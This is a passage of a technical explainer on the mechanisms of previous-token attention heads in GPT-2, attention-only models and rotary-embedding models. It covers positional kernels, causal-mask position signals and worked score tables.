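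L0H7's token-token term ranges from about −4.4 to 3.9 and favours tokens that often come just before the current one. When the current token is "iens", the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary is " sap", which completes "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues score all 50,257 tokens as possible partners for each current token and use AUROC to measure how well these scores rank the pairs that are frequent in OpenWebText above the rest, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. L0H7 has the highest average of the twelve heads, at 0.88. L0H1 averages 0.40, slightly worse than chance, which fits a head that attends to copies of the current token, since few words regularly follow themselves.

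In ordinary text, L0H7's position and token terms often favour the same token, because the token one place back is also a likely predecessor. The token effects are large enough to matter, since a pair at the top of the range gets nearly 50 times the attention weight of a pair that scores zero at the same position.

L0H7 is a local head, not a strict previous-token head. Its positional preference covers the last few tokens, and the token terms influence which of them it attends to. This is useful for a head that joins pieces of a word, but L0H7's results don't transfer directly to a head with a sharp peak at offset 1.

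### Attention as a positional factor times a content factor

The positional kernel from *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* gives another way to divide first-layer attention. For a current token at position $n$, the attention to position $j$ is approximately

$$a_{nj} \approx \frac{\text{pos}_j \cdot c(x_j)}{\sum_{k \le n} \text{pos}_k \cdot c(x_k)}$$

where $\text{pos}_j$ is the kernel and $c(x_j)$ the content factor, both computed for the current token and position. The kernel is the pattern the head would have if every position held the same token.

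LayerNorm stands in the way of an exact product, for the reason given above. The paper therefore approximates each key by two parts:

$$k_j \approx \frac{(t_j + p_n)\,W_K}{|t_j + p_n|} + \frac{(p_j - p_n)\,W_K}{\sqrt{|p_j|^2 + C^2}}$$

Both parts are also multiplied by a constant. The left part treats the token as if it stood at the current position, so it no longer depends on $j$'s place in the text. The right part contains only positions, with a constant $C$ in place of the length of the token embedding. This is the crude step, since that length varies. Subtracting $p_n$ limits the resulting error, because $p_j - p_n$ is small for positions near the current one, where most first-layer heads put most of their attention.

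The resulting kernels come in three types. Local kernels concentrate on nearby positions, slowly decaying kernels spread over many more, and uniform kernels weight all positions almost equally. The kernels tend to keep their shape as the current position moves through the text. In GPT-2 small, L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7 have local kernels covering roughly the last five tokens. The kernels of L0H5 and L0H11 are close to uniform, and those of the other seven heads decay slowly over about 50 tokens.

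The steeper the kernel, the harder it is for tokens to redirect the head, because the ratio between two attention weights is the ratio of their kernel values times the ratio of their content factors. If the kernel falls by a factor of $e$ over 50 tokens, neighbouring positions differ by only 2%, so a slight difference in content factors can decide which neighbour gets more attention. If the kernel gives the previous token twenty times as much weight as any other, another token would need a content factor more than twenty times the previous token's to get more attention. The positional margin is the natural log of this kernel ratio, so a ratio of 20 is a margin of about 3.

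We can't tell from a head's kernel shape how much its content factor varies. L0H1 has a slowly decaying kernel, like L0H9, but in practice its content factor for identical tokens determines where it attends. Among the slowly decaying heads, L0H0, L0H6 and L0H8 weight stop words (very common words such as "the") differently from other tokens, so the total in the denominator varies more between texts, especially between prose and code.

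The approximation typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to the wrong positions, but the paper measured this only on six slowly decaying heads, not on L0H7 or the other local heads. A head that puts most of its attention on one or two tokens could be more sensitive to small errors in a score. The factorisation is a good way to think about previous-token heads, but its accuracy for them is unproven.

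### A previous-token head with and without its tokens

L0H3 in the two-layer attention-only model from the earlier sections is a clean previous-token head, unlike any of these GPT-2 heads. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* compares L0H3's attention when computed from position embeddings alone, from token embeddings alone, and from both. This is one blog post's analysis, run on random tokens.

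With position embeddings alone, nearly all of the attention goes to the previous token. The current token and the token two back have the next-highest scores, which are about equal. With token embeddings alone, nearly all of the attention goes to the marker at the start of the text.

With both position and token identity, L0H3 divides its attention mainly between the previous token and the start marker. The previous token's two neighbours get about 0.07 each, compared with almost nothing in the position-only run. The previous token can therefore get at most 0.86, about twelve times as much as either neighbour. If we treat the average pattern as though it came from a single set of scores, the previous token's score is at most about 2.5 higher than either neighbour's.

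The start marker's share of attention is an effect of token identity. In the separate runs, the marker's token embedding attracts the attention, and the position embeddings reduce it. In normal use, this attention could easily be mistaken for a positional preference for the beginning of the text, because the marker always stands at position 0.

The 0.07 on each neighbour is harder to interpret. One possible cause is the normalisation effect described in the first section. If the model normalises its inputs, and the token and position embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, adding the token embedding shrinks the position parts of the query and the key by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ each, so the position-position score halves, whatever the token is. The 0.07 could also reflect a real effect of content. Since the plotted patterns are averages, it could even come from one sequence in fourteen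 where nearly all of the attention goes to that neighbour.

Another head in the same layer attends mostly two places back, with a much weaker positional preference. With position embeddings alone, it gives about 0.59 of its attention to the token two back, 0.28 to the previous token and 0.10 to the token three back. The margin between the top two is $\ln(0.59/0.28)$, or about 0.75. With the tokens present, the pattern is more spread out and looks like a weighted average of roughly the last five tokens.

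Halving this head's scores would flatten its pattern considerably, even without any content effect. Halving the scores is the same as taking the square root of each weight and rescaling, which turns 0.59, 0.28 and 0.10 into roughly 0.48, 0.33 and 0.20, ignoring the small remainder. It also halves the margin between the top two scores to less than 0.4, so a modest score difference due to token identity would be enough to move the peak.

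## How do heads in later layers find the previous token?

From the second layer on, heads also read the outputs of earlier heads and of the MLPs, the feed-forward networks that follow attention in each layer. GPT-2 small's cleanest previous-token heads are all in these later layers, and they barely need the fine detail of the position embeddings.

The August 2023 analysis that also counted GPT-2 small's heads with a strong offset-1 diagonal averaged the model's position embeddings in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions received the same vector. A head that found the previous token by comparing these vectors could only have narrowed it down to a group of ten. Yet the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 hardly changed. The model could still distinguish the order of two adjacent words, and its performance started to break down only with groups of 50 or 100.

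Most other heads also changed little. L0H4 and L0H7, two of the local first-layer heads from the previous section, were exceptions, which makes sense because first-layer heads have no source of position information other than the position embeddings. The later heads must have another source. The experiment shows that they can work without the fine detail in the position embeddings, but they may still use the embeddings in normal operation.

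### What the causal mask supplies

The proposed source is the causal mask. Suppose an early head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens it can see. Its output at position $i$ is then the running mean of the values so far, $m_i$, which changes at every step by

$$m_i - m_{i-1} = \frac{v_i - m_{i-1}}{i+1}$$

The running mean can therefore differ between two positions even if their position embeddings are identical.

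This has two limits. The steps shrink as the text gets longer, with the mean moving a tenth of the way toward $v_i$ at position 9 but only a five-hundredth of the way at position 499. And if all the values are the same, the mean never moves, so the mask can only create a position signal if something already distinguishes some of the tokens, such as a marker at the start or the position embeddings.

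Models can learn position from the causal mask alone, without any position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, found that models trained this way were competitive with standard ones, and that probes could recover absolute position from their internal states. They conjectured that the models infer how many tokens precede each position. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, traced position information through a version of TinyLlama that they had trained further without position encodings. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct average vectors, but by the seventh layer, all positions did. Removing the position part of the first four tokens' vectors inside attention raised perplexity,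 a measure of prediction error, from 7.56 to over 1,000. Removing it from the next 250 or so tokens raised it only to 13.36.

The signal spreads from the start of the text, but it may be too coarse to distinguish neighbouring tokens far from the start. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) argues that the mask does not amount to a position encoding. In its experiments, models with only the mask could learn a preference for the beginning of a sequence but not for the end, while models with sine-wave or rotary encodings learned both. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position affects attention in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, beyond the effect of offset. The effect was concentrated in the first five positions and was small after the first 25. They attribute 49% to 80%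 of the effect in the first five positions to the mask.

In *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025) suggest a signal that might be more useful over short distances. In models without position encodings, nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones, sometimes before any training. Running means would produce this pattern, since neighbouring positions average almost the same tokens.

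### The position signal inside GPT-2

The 2023 analysis measured the position signal in GPT-2 small by feeding the model one token repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average vector at each layer. The remainder varied only with position and was almost the same whichever token was repeated. Before the first layer, it is the learned position embeddings, which form a helix. At layer 2 it is still a helix in nearly the same three-dimensional subspace, but with a different shape. A later head therefore reads a different position signal from the one in the embedding table.

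The measurement doesn't show that the mask produced the change. Every token in the prompt is the same, so a running mean can vary only because the position embeddings do, or because of a start marker. MLPs can also reshape the signal. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found this in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, when they studied why later heads attend to the first token. Swapping the first two positions' raw embeddings after the first layer left 99% of this attention in place, while swapping the signals the first-layer MLP made from them left 6%.

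This can't solve the averaging puzzle, though, because an MLP processes each position separately. It produces the same output at any two positions with the same token and position vector. The model needs attention to distinguish positions within a group of ten, since attention combines different sets of tokens at different positions.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) identified five GPT-2 small heads that write position information: L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7. L1H3, L1H8 and L2H7 attend mostly to the start marker rather than evenly to all tokens. The marker's value is the same at every position, but the amount of attention these heads give it is a smooth function of the current position's embedding, so the size of its contribution helps to encode how far into the text the model is.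 L1H2 instead attends to nearby tokens, with a median offset of 1.

These heads write a second position code that is at least roughly as large as the embedding's own and lies mostly in new directions. When Adler and colleagues removed this code from the heads' outputs, the model's loss rose by 0.0117 nats, compared with 0.0011 when they removed a random subspace of the same size. Attention patterns changed most in layer 2, which contains L2H2. This supports the idea that early heads supply later ones with new position information, although here much of it comes from the position embeddings rather than from counting tokens under the mask.

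It is less clear that previous-token heads use this code. Removing it hurt predictions inside numbers most (a rise of 0.028) and slightly improved predictions of the later pieces of split words (a fall of 0.006). Previous-token heads are usually thought to help join split words, so those predictions should have got worse if the heads depended heavily on the code.

### How L2H2 picks out the previous token

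Even with a good position signal, selecting exactly one token back is hard, because the position vectors lie on a smooth curve and neighbouring ones are very similar. If we treat one turn of the helix as a circle, with an angle $\omega$ between neighbouring positions, a query that points at the previous position gives the score from the first section, $\cos(\omega(i-j-1))$. This score is highest at the previous token, but a cosine is nearly flat around its peak, so the neighbouring tokens score only $1-\cos\omega$ lower, or about $\omega^2/2$.

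L2H2 appears to use the steepest part of the curve instead. If the query points along the tangent at the current position, the score is

$$\sin(\omega(j-i))$$

which rises by about $\omega$ per position near $j = i$. With a made-up angle of 0.05, the difference between neighbours is 0.05 instead of 0.00125, forty times as large. The larger difference is harder for other information in the residual stream to swamp.

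Before masking, L2H2's scores rise towards later positions, including those after the current token. The mask removes the future positions, but the rise alone would still favor the current token over the previous one, so something else has to reverse that order, as with the first-layer slope in the previous section. The heatmap of L2H2's scores has a dark line along the main diagonal, where each token is scored against itself. The 2023 analysis explains this line as a penalty on tokens that match the current one.

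In a simple version of this mechanism, with slope $c$ per position and penalty $m$, the score at offset $d$ is

$$s(d) = -c\,d - m \cdot [x_{i-d} = x_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The table uses made-up values, $c = 1$ and $m = 4$, and assumes a long text with no other matches.

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, previous token different | −4 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
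| Attention | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Score, previous token identical | −4 | −5 | −2 | −3 |
| Attention | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

In the usual case, the previous token gets most of the attention, but the tokens just before it also get a fair amount. A larger penalty doesn't concentrate attention on the previous token much more. Even if the penalty removes the current token completely, the previous token gets at most $1 - e^{-c}$ of the attention, or 0.63 here, and only a steeper slope can raise that limit. This would explain why L2H2 and L3H3 have untidy patterns. Their second-strongest diagonals average about a third of their strongest, as a slope of about 1.1 would give if the second-strongest is at offset 2.

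The last two rows of the table show the expected failure at a doubled word, where the head attends mainly to the token two back. A purely positional head couldn't make this error. The slope is positional, but the head rules out the current token by comparing content.

The 2023 analysis reports a previous-token pattern that broke at a repeated token, but the example it describes comes from one prompt and from L4H11, not L2H2. In that analysis, six early heads have the dark diagonal: L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7. L4H11 doesn't have one, so explaining its error takes a further step.

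### What does L4H11 match on?

A plot of L4H11's scores has a bright line one place below the main diagonal, because the head gives the previous token an especially high score rather than giving the current token an especially low one. Comparing two tokens' own embeddings can't produce this pattern in general, since neighbouring tokens need not resemble each other. One hypothesis, from the 2023 analysis, is that L4H11 collects signals left by the earlier, messier previous-token heads.

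Two interventions support this. The first prevented every fifth position from attending to the position before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern even though the position embeddings were unchanged. The second averaged the position signal, as measured with repeated tokens, in groups of ten. This badly damaged L2H2's pattern when done just before L2H2, but did little damage to L4H11's when done just before L4H11.

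So L4H11 depends on something that earlier heads move from the previous position, but the blocking experiment doesn't show what. When an early head attends to the previous token, it copies a transformed version of that position's whole residual vector. That vector can contain the token's identity, its position and some of its context, and blocking the attention stops the head from copying any of them.

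If L4H11 matches on identity, its query encodes something like "the previous token was *cat*", and its keys encode which tokens are *cat*. This would explain why averaging the position signal has so little effect. But an earlier *cat* would match too, and commas and common words recur constantly. A head that used identity alone would split its attention among all the copies, which is hard to reconcile with L4H11's clean attention pattern. L4H11 would also need position or context to select the right copy.

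If L4H11 matches on position, its query contains the copied position of the previous token and its keys contain their own positions. Distant copies of a word would then cause no trouble. The averaging experiment counts against this because it blurs the positions in the keys, but it isn't decisive because the signal it blurred was measured on a prompt of one repeated token. On that prompt, the penalty for matching the current token applies equally to every token and cancels in the softmax, so heads like L2H2 wouldn't single out the previous token. The measured signal could therefore lack any position information that these heads copy from the previous token in ordinary text, and that information would survive the averaging.

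The repeated-token error fits both explanations. If the earlier heads skip a repeated token and copy from the token two back, L4H11 receives the wrong identity and the wrong position. The error still suggests that the model compares content at some step, even though L4H11 is almost purely positional by the variability measure.

A better test would leave the last two tokens unchanged and place a copy of the previous token twenty places back. Some attention should move to the copy if the head matches on identity, but none should if it matches on position. L4H11's role as a collector of earlier signals is well supported, but the content of those signals remains an inference until someone runs a test like this.

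### Separating position from context at any layer

The four-term split from the first section needs a position vector and a token vector, which are only available separately at the input. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, get around this by averaging over many texts. Let $h_{c,t}$ be the vector at position $t$ of text $c$, at any layer. They write it as

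$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part, $\text{pos}_t$, is the mean at position $t$ across texts, minus $\mu$. The context part, $\text{ctx}_c$, is the mean over text $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left after subtracting these three terms. Dong and colleagues used the same kind of averaging to find their position vectors.

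Suppose there are two texts with two positions each, and each vector has a single coordinate. Text A has the values 4 and 5, and text B has 4 and 7, so the mean is $\mu = 5$. The first position averages 4 and the second 6, so their position parts are −1 and +1. Text A averages 4.5 and text B 5.5, so their context parts are −0.5 and +0.5.

| | Value | $\mu$ | Position | Context | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
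| Text A, first position | 4 | 5 | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Text A, second position | 5 | 5 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Text B, first position | 4 | 5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Text B, second position | 7 | 5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Song and Zhong then combine the context part and the remainder into one non-positional part. If we leave out $\mu$ for simplicity, the query-key product again has four terms. Suppose the head multiplies the query by the key and flips the sign, so $W = -1$. When the head attends from the second position, the previous token's advantage over the current one is as follows.

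| Term (query–key) | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Position–position | +2 | +2 |
| Position–nonpositional | −1 | +1 |
| Nonpositional–position | −2 | +2 |
| Nonpositional–nonpositional | +1 | +1 |
| Total | 0 | +6 |

The position-position term is the same in both texts and by itself would give the previous token 0.88 of the attention. With all four terms, the previous token gets 0.5 in text A and more than 0.99 in text B.

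Song and Zhong conclude that in trained models, the position-position term mostly determines attention to neighbouring tokens, while the nonpositional-nonpositional term produces attention to identical tokens. They also show that the position-position term tends to produce local attention because GPT-2's position parts change smoothly along the text, so if the term is high at one position, it is high at the positions next to it. In more than 43% of GPT-2's heads, the position-position term is highest at the current token for over 80% of positions when $\mu$ is added back to the position parts.

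This fits the account of L2H2. A smooth positional term brings attention close to the current token but can't easily produce a sharp dip at exactly one position, while the penalty for matching tokens can. L4H11, which Song and Zhong also plot, has a sharp peak at offset 1 instead, which is equally hard to build from a smooth curve.

Averaging over texts also has limits. The context part is the same at every position of a text, so it can't be used to distinguish one token from the next. Most of a token's identity ends up in the remainder, along with any trace of the previous token. Song and Zhong describe the remainder as not negligible but leave it largely unstudied, even though the evidence for identity matching in L4H11 would be there.

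The position part can also include effects that aren't strictly positional. If early heads copy the previous token's position correctly except after a repeated word, the average over texts will contain a nearly perfect copy of that position, and the failures will go into the remainder. The position-position term would then make L4H11 look positional, even though the early heads that supply its position information found it by comparing tokens.

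## Does rotary position embedding make these heads more positional?

GPT-2 represents each position with a vector, and its heads must use those vectors to locate the previous token. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) makes every head's attention scores depend directly on the offset between tokens, so even a first-layer head can attend one place back. This makes a clean previous-token head easier to build, but the head still isn't purely positional, because the tokens also affect the scores and can even change which offset scores highest.

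### One rotating pair of coordinates

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Take a pair with frequency $\theta$, measured in radians per token. The head rotates the query pair at position $i$ by $\theta i$ and the key pair at position $j$ by $\theta j$. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the dot product changes only through the angle between the two. With $d = i - j$ for the offset, the pair contributes

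$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\theta d - \psi)$$

where $\psi$ is the angle from the query to the key before rotation. The contribution is highest when the rotation exactly makes up for that angle, at $d = \psi/\theta$. With $\theta = 1$ and $\psi = 1$, the pair favours the previous token.

The head's score is the sum over all pairs, divided by a constant. The absolute positions have dropped out, and *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves that this holds for any query and key matrices. (In later layers the queries and keys can still contain position information recovered from the causal mask.)

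The formula has no position vector to subtract, because the rotation acts on queries and keys computed from the tokens. A longer query or key makes the wave taller, and a change in the direction of either changes $\psi$, which moves the peak. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) proposes removing $\psi$ from the score so that tokens can change the height of each wave but not the offset at which it peaks. Every wave would then peak at offset 0 unless the model added a fixed angle.

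### A split that works for RoPE

The four-term split from the first section can be rebuilt by averaging over tokens. Write each query as the mean query plus the current token's deviation from it, and each key in the same way:

$$q_i = \bar q + \tilde q_i, \qquad k_j = \bar k + \tilde k_j$$

If $R_d$ is the matrix that turns each pair back by its frequency times $d$, the score (leaving out the constant) becomes

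$$s_{ij} = \bar q R_d \bar k^\top + \bar q R_d \tilde k_j^\top + \tilde q_i R_d \bar k^\top + \tilde q_i R_d \tilde k_j^\top$$

The product of the two means depends only on the offset, so it is the positional term. The other three are content terms, of which one depends on the attended token, one on the current token, and one on both. All three also contain $R_d$, so a token's effect depends on how far back it is.

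In a made-up example, one pair has frequency 1, the mean query has length 1, and the mean key has length 10 and points 1 radian ahead of the mean query. The positional term is $10\cos(d-1)$. If one token's key points another radian ahead, its score is $10\cos(d-2)$.

| Offset of that token | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional term | 5.4 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Content term | −9.6 | −4.6 | +4.6 |
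| Total score | −4.2 | 5.4 | 10.0 |

The token gets less attention when it is one place back and more when it is two places back. GPT-2's token-token term would add the same amount at every offset, apart from the effect of LayerNorm. In a RoPE model, a pair of dimensions that rotates very slowly behaves more like this, because $R_d$ barely rotates it over short distances.

The positional term equals the average score only if the two tokens are independent. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* assumes this and excludes offset 0, where the query and key come from the same token. The exclusion is awkward for a previous-token head, because the current token is one of the previous token's closest competitors for attention. Neighbouring tokens in ordinary text aren't independent either, so the last content term needn't average to zero.

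Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Encoding via Token-Aware Phase Attention*, average the whole score at each pair of positions instead, which puts these regular associations into the positional part. They call the result "intrinsic distance bias" and treat it as a flaw because it can make a model attend too little to relevant tokens that are far away, but the same bias makes previous-token heads useful.

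*Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (Jonasson, 2025) computes the product of the means one pair at a time, mainly in Phi-1. In that model's fastest pair, which turns 1 radian per token, the heads with the longest mean vectors tend to have an angle of about 1 radian between query and key, which favours the previous token.

Jonasson also shows that averaging the keys can hide attention sinks. In one head, a slowly rotating pair of dimensions gives a positive dot product with the mean query for only two of more than 800 keys, those of the end-of-text marker and the first newline. Both tokens become attention sinks. Two keys barely change an average over 800, so the positional term doesn't show how much attention they attract.

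### How to get a single peak one place back

Suppose every token has the same query and the same key, and in each pair the key is ahead of the query by an angle equal to that pair's frequency $\theta$. The content terms are then zero, and each pair contributes a multiple of $\cos(\theta(d-1))$, which peaks at the previous token. One pair isn't enough to single out that token, because the cosine repeats as $d$ grows. The table shows the result for one pair with a frequency of 1, and then with a second pair added at a frequency of 0.1.

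| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 45 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Frequency 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | −0.31 | 1.00 |
| Sum | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.79 | 0.69 | 1.99 |

With the fast pair alone, the token seven back scores almost as high as the previous token, and the token 45 back is practically tied with it. If the vectors are long enough to multiply these scores by 10, the previous token still gets only 1.5 times as much attention as the token seven back. Adding the slow pair raises that ratio to 8.5 and removes the tie at 45. The slow pair hardly helps separate the previous token from the current token or the token two back, so the fast pair is still needed for that. At 64 tokens back, both waves are near their peaks again, so longer texts need even slower pairs.

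Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, use the same construction to prove that a RoPE head can give the previous token arbitrarily close to all of its attention in texts up to any fixed length. Their proof works even with one frequency. Steps of 1 radian never add up to an exact number of full turns, so the previous token always scores higher than any other, and longer vectors widen the gap. In practice, the vectors would have to be impractically long. To give the previous token 99 times as much attention as the token 45 back, the fast pair alone would need a peak score of about 29,000.

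In a Phi-1 head that attends to the nearest few tokens, a slowly rotating pair of dimensions suppresses distant peaks in the attention scores. Jonasson removed this pair, which never completes a turn within the model's context, from the head's positional term. Up to about 50 tokens back, the removal shifted all the scores by roughly the same amount, which the softmax cancels. Further back, the waves from the other pairs peaked again, and the head would have attended to distant tokens at certain intervals.

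Fast pairs also do most of the work of ranking the previous token above the current one. The cosine expands into

$$\cos(\theta(d-1)) = \cos\theta\cos(\theta d) + \sin\theta\sin(\theta d)$$

The first part peaks at offset 0, and only the second part can move the peak to offset 1. The second part's weight, $\sin\theta$, is 0.84 for a frequency of 1 and 0.10 for a frequency of 0.1.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports a related pattern in a comparison of seven models. In those with RoPE, heads whose rotating coordinates carry more directional information tend to have higher previous-token scores, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53. The same calculation with made-up coordinate pairs shows no significant relationship in GPT-2, OPT-1.3B or GPT-Neo-1.3B, which use learned position embeddings. In the RoPE models, these heads' attention scores peak one place back and then oscillate with distance,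 as expected for a sum of cosines.

### The "purely positional" heads in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues describe several heads in Gemma 7B as purely positional. One is a previous-token head in the first layer (head 8 in their numbering). The others are "diagonal" heads in the first and last layers, which attend to the current token. Most of the model's heads have their longest query and key components in slowly rotating pairs, but these heads rely heavily on the fastest pairs. This pattern is consistent enough that the researchers could use it to find positional heads.

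They also list the previous-token head's scores for the first seven tokens after the start marker in one prompt. The last row here is the difference.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of previous token | 31.04 | 35.31 | 18.91 | 19.72 | 18.96 | 17.46 | 13.67 |
| Score of current token | 3.29 | 5.21 | −1.46 | 4.23 | 4.61 | 2.47 | 3.08 |
| Margin | 27.75 | 30.10 | 20.37 | 15.49 | 14.35 | 14.99 | 10.59 |

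All the scores in the first row are for offset 1. In the first layer of a RoPE model, the queries and keys contain only token information, so a score at a fixed offset can change only if the tokens do. The spread from 13.67 to 35.31 therefore comes entirely from content. This variation doesn't cancel in the softmax, because the margin over the current token varies by almost 20.

Yet this would be nearly invisible on a heatmap, because even with the smallest margin, the previous token gets about 40,000 times as much attention as the current one. The head has large content terms and an even larger positional preference, at least relative to the current token. The published scores don't cover the token two back, or the start marker once it is more than one place away, so we can't tell how close their scores come to the previous token's.

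The scores also measure how closely each head follows the construction in the proof. If the query and the key lined up perfectly in every pair after rotation, the score would equal the product of their lengths. On the six tokens with complete figures, the first-layer diagonal head reaches 70% to 81% of that maximum, but the previous-token head only 18% to 45%. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger gap for the previous-token head, because it has to learn a rotation as well as an alignment. Their description of the learned solution as "strikingly similar" to the theoretical one fits the diagonal head better.

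The label "purely positional" is based on inspected attention patterns, the heads' use of fast frequencies, and small samples of scores like this one. The evidence doesn't include a test that replaces the tokens while holding positions fixed, or a comparison of different types of token. Measuring attention variability, as Vig and Belinkov did for GPT-2, would have tested the label directly.

A head can use fast pairs to locate the previous token even when its attention to that token depends on content. Another Gemma head that Barbero and colleagues studied attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. An apostrophe one place back scores about 7, the start marker about 2, and most other tokens below zero. The head uses fast pairs to detect that the apostrophe is one place back, and a slow pair to favour the marker. The slow pair contributes about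 −5.3 for an ordinary token and +1.6 for the marker, after the usual division by the square root of the head dimension.

### What a head without position encoding cannot do

Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head with no position encoding can't learn a previous-token pattern. Their counterexample is a start marker followed by the same token twice. Without position information, the two copies have identical keys, so the second copy attends equally to both. The first copy therefore gets at most half of the attention, while the pattern requires it to get nearly all.

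The first of the result's two conditions is that the head works in isolation, so both copies of the token enter it as the same vector. This is always true in the first layer of a model without position encoding. It may not be true in later layers, because earlier heads can use the causal mask to give the copies different vectors. The proof therefore doesn't rule out previous-token heads in later layers, and Barbero and colleagues state that it doesn't cover sequences of heads.

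The second condition requires the head to succeed at every position of every text up to the chosen length. One doubled token is enough to break this rule, so the proof doesn't exclude a head that finds the previous token in most texts by matching content.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a RoPE head, apart from degenerate cases, attends unevenly even when every token in the input is the same. The causal mask alone can't produce this unevenness.

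### Are queries and keys nearly constant in practice?

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, looked for near-constant queries and keys in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They selected heads whose attention at some offset from 0 to 4 averaged at least 0.1 across 500 documents of 6,000 tokens each. A head can meet this threshold with 90% of its attention elsewhere, so the results describe a much broader group than previous-token heads.

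When they replaced the documents with random tokens, the average attention at the chosen offset was generally similar or higher, and in most heads it stayed above half of its original value. They conclude that the pattern comes from the architecture, not the meaning of the text. Like the random-token tests on GPT-2, this shows that the heads don't need familiar word pairs, but individual tokens could still affect their attention.

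Their measurements of the queries and keys are more informative. For each head, they calculated the fraction of the queries' and keys' total squared length that lies along a single direction before rotation. A value of 1 would mean that all the vectors lie along the same line. In each model, the average over the selected heads exceeded 0.9 for the queries, the keys, or both. The vectors' lengths also varied little, by at most 12% on average.

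By these figures, the content terms are small compared with the vectors, but not necessarily compared with the positional margin. If 90% of the squared length of the keys lies along their mean, the typical deviation is still a third as long as the mean. In a head with scores in the tens, a deviation of that size could change a score by several points, which matters if the next-highest score is only a few points lower.

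In the first layer, Cheng and colleagues trace the shared direction to two sources. In Gemma and Llama, token embeddings all point roughly the same way, and the head's matrices pick out that common part. Qwen2.5 instead adds large bias vectors to its queries and keys. It adds them before the rotation, so their product becomes $b_Q R_d b_K^\top$, a positional term that doesn't depend on the tokens. In GPT-2, by contrast, the key bias cancels in the softmax.

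Fast frequencies matter most in all three models. Cheng and colleagues left six fast, six medium or six slow pairs unrotated and remeasured attention at the chosen offset. Attention fell most without the fast rotations and least without the slow ones.

They also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head in a simplified two-layer model. In that model, the first layer's queries and keys read only a component shared by every token, so the content terms are zero by design. The proof therefore doesn't show whether trained heads ignore content.

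### When the current token chooses the offset

Even if every key points the same way, a head can still depend on content, because queries that differ between tokens let the current token determine the offset. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a 12-layer RoPE model with one head per layer on a task that requires this. The input contains numbers that set how many places back the model must look, with "1" for the previous token and "2" for the one before it.

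The model learned heads whose keys point in nearly the same direction and whose queries point in different directions for different numbers, so each query lines up with the key at the right offset. Urrutia and colleagues classify these heads as positional using the shuffle test from the second section, which never changes the current token. But changing the current token from "1" to "2" moves their attention, so they aren't purely positional in the sense used here. In the split above, the term that combines the query's deviation with the mean key determines the offset they attend to.

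This result shows that near-constant keys don't rule out this behaviour. But the task rewards it, so previous-token heads in language models may not behave the same way.

The preferred offset can also change even if the tokens stay the same. Developers often extend a model's context by lowering its RoPE frequencies, which leaves the learned angle between query and key unchanged. In a single pair with $\psi = 1$, halving the frequency from 1 to 0.5 moves the peak from offset 1 to offset 2. According to *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), rescaling every head in the same way makes heads that look one token back drift towards earlier positions. The paper proposes learning separate frequencies for each head. A head that drifts like this is no less positional, but it may no longer be a previous-token head.

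## On which tokens does a previous-token head look elsewhere?

The fullest list of these exceptions, where the head attends to something other than the previous token, comes from a 2022 study that applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified L0H0 as the model's previous-token head by eye, from its attention patterns on a short piece of web text. There were exceptions even in that text, and a closer look at longer passages found several that recur.

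| Trigger | Where L0H0 attends |
|---|---|
| The previous token is part of a curly apostrophe or quotation mark | Further back (in "I’ve", from "ve" to "I") |
| The previous token is "a" or "an" | Two places back |
| The current token is "." or "to" | More than usual to the current token |
| The current token is " Barcelona" (one example) | Substantially to the start marker |

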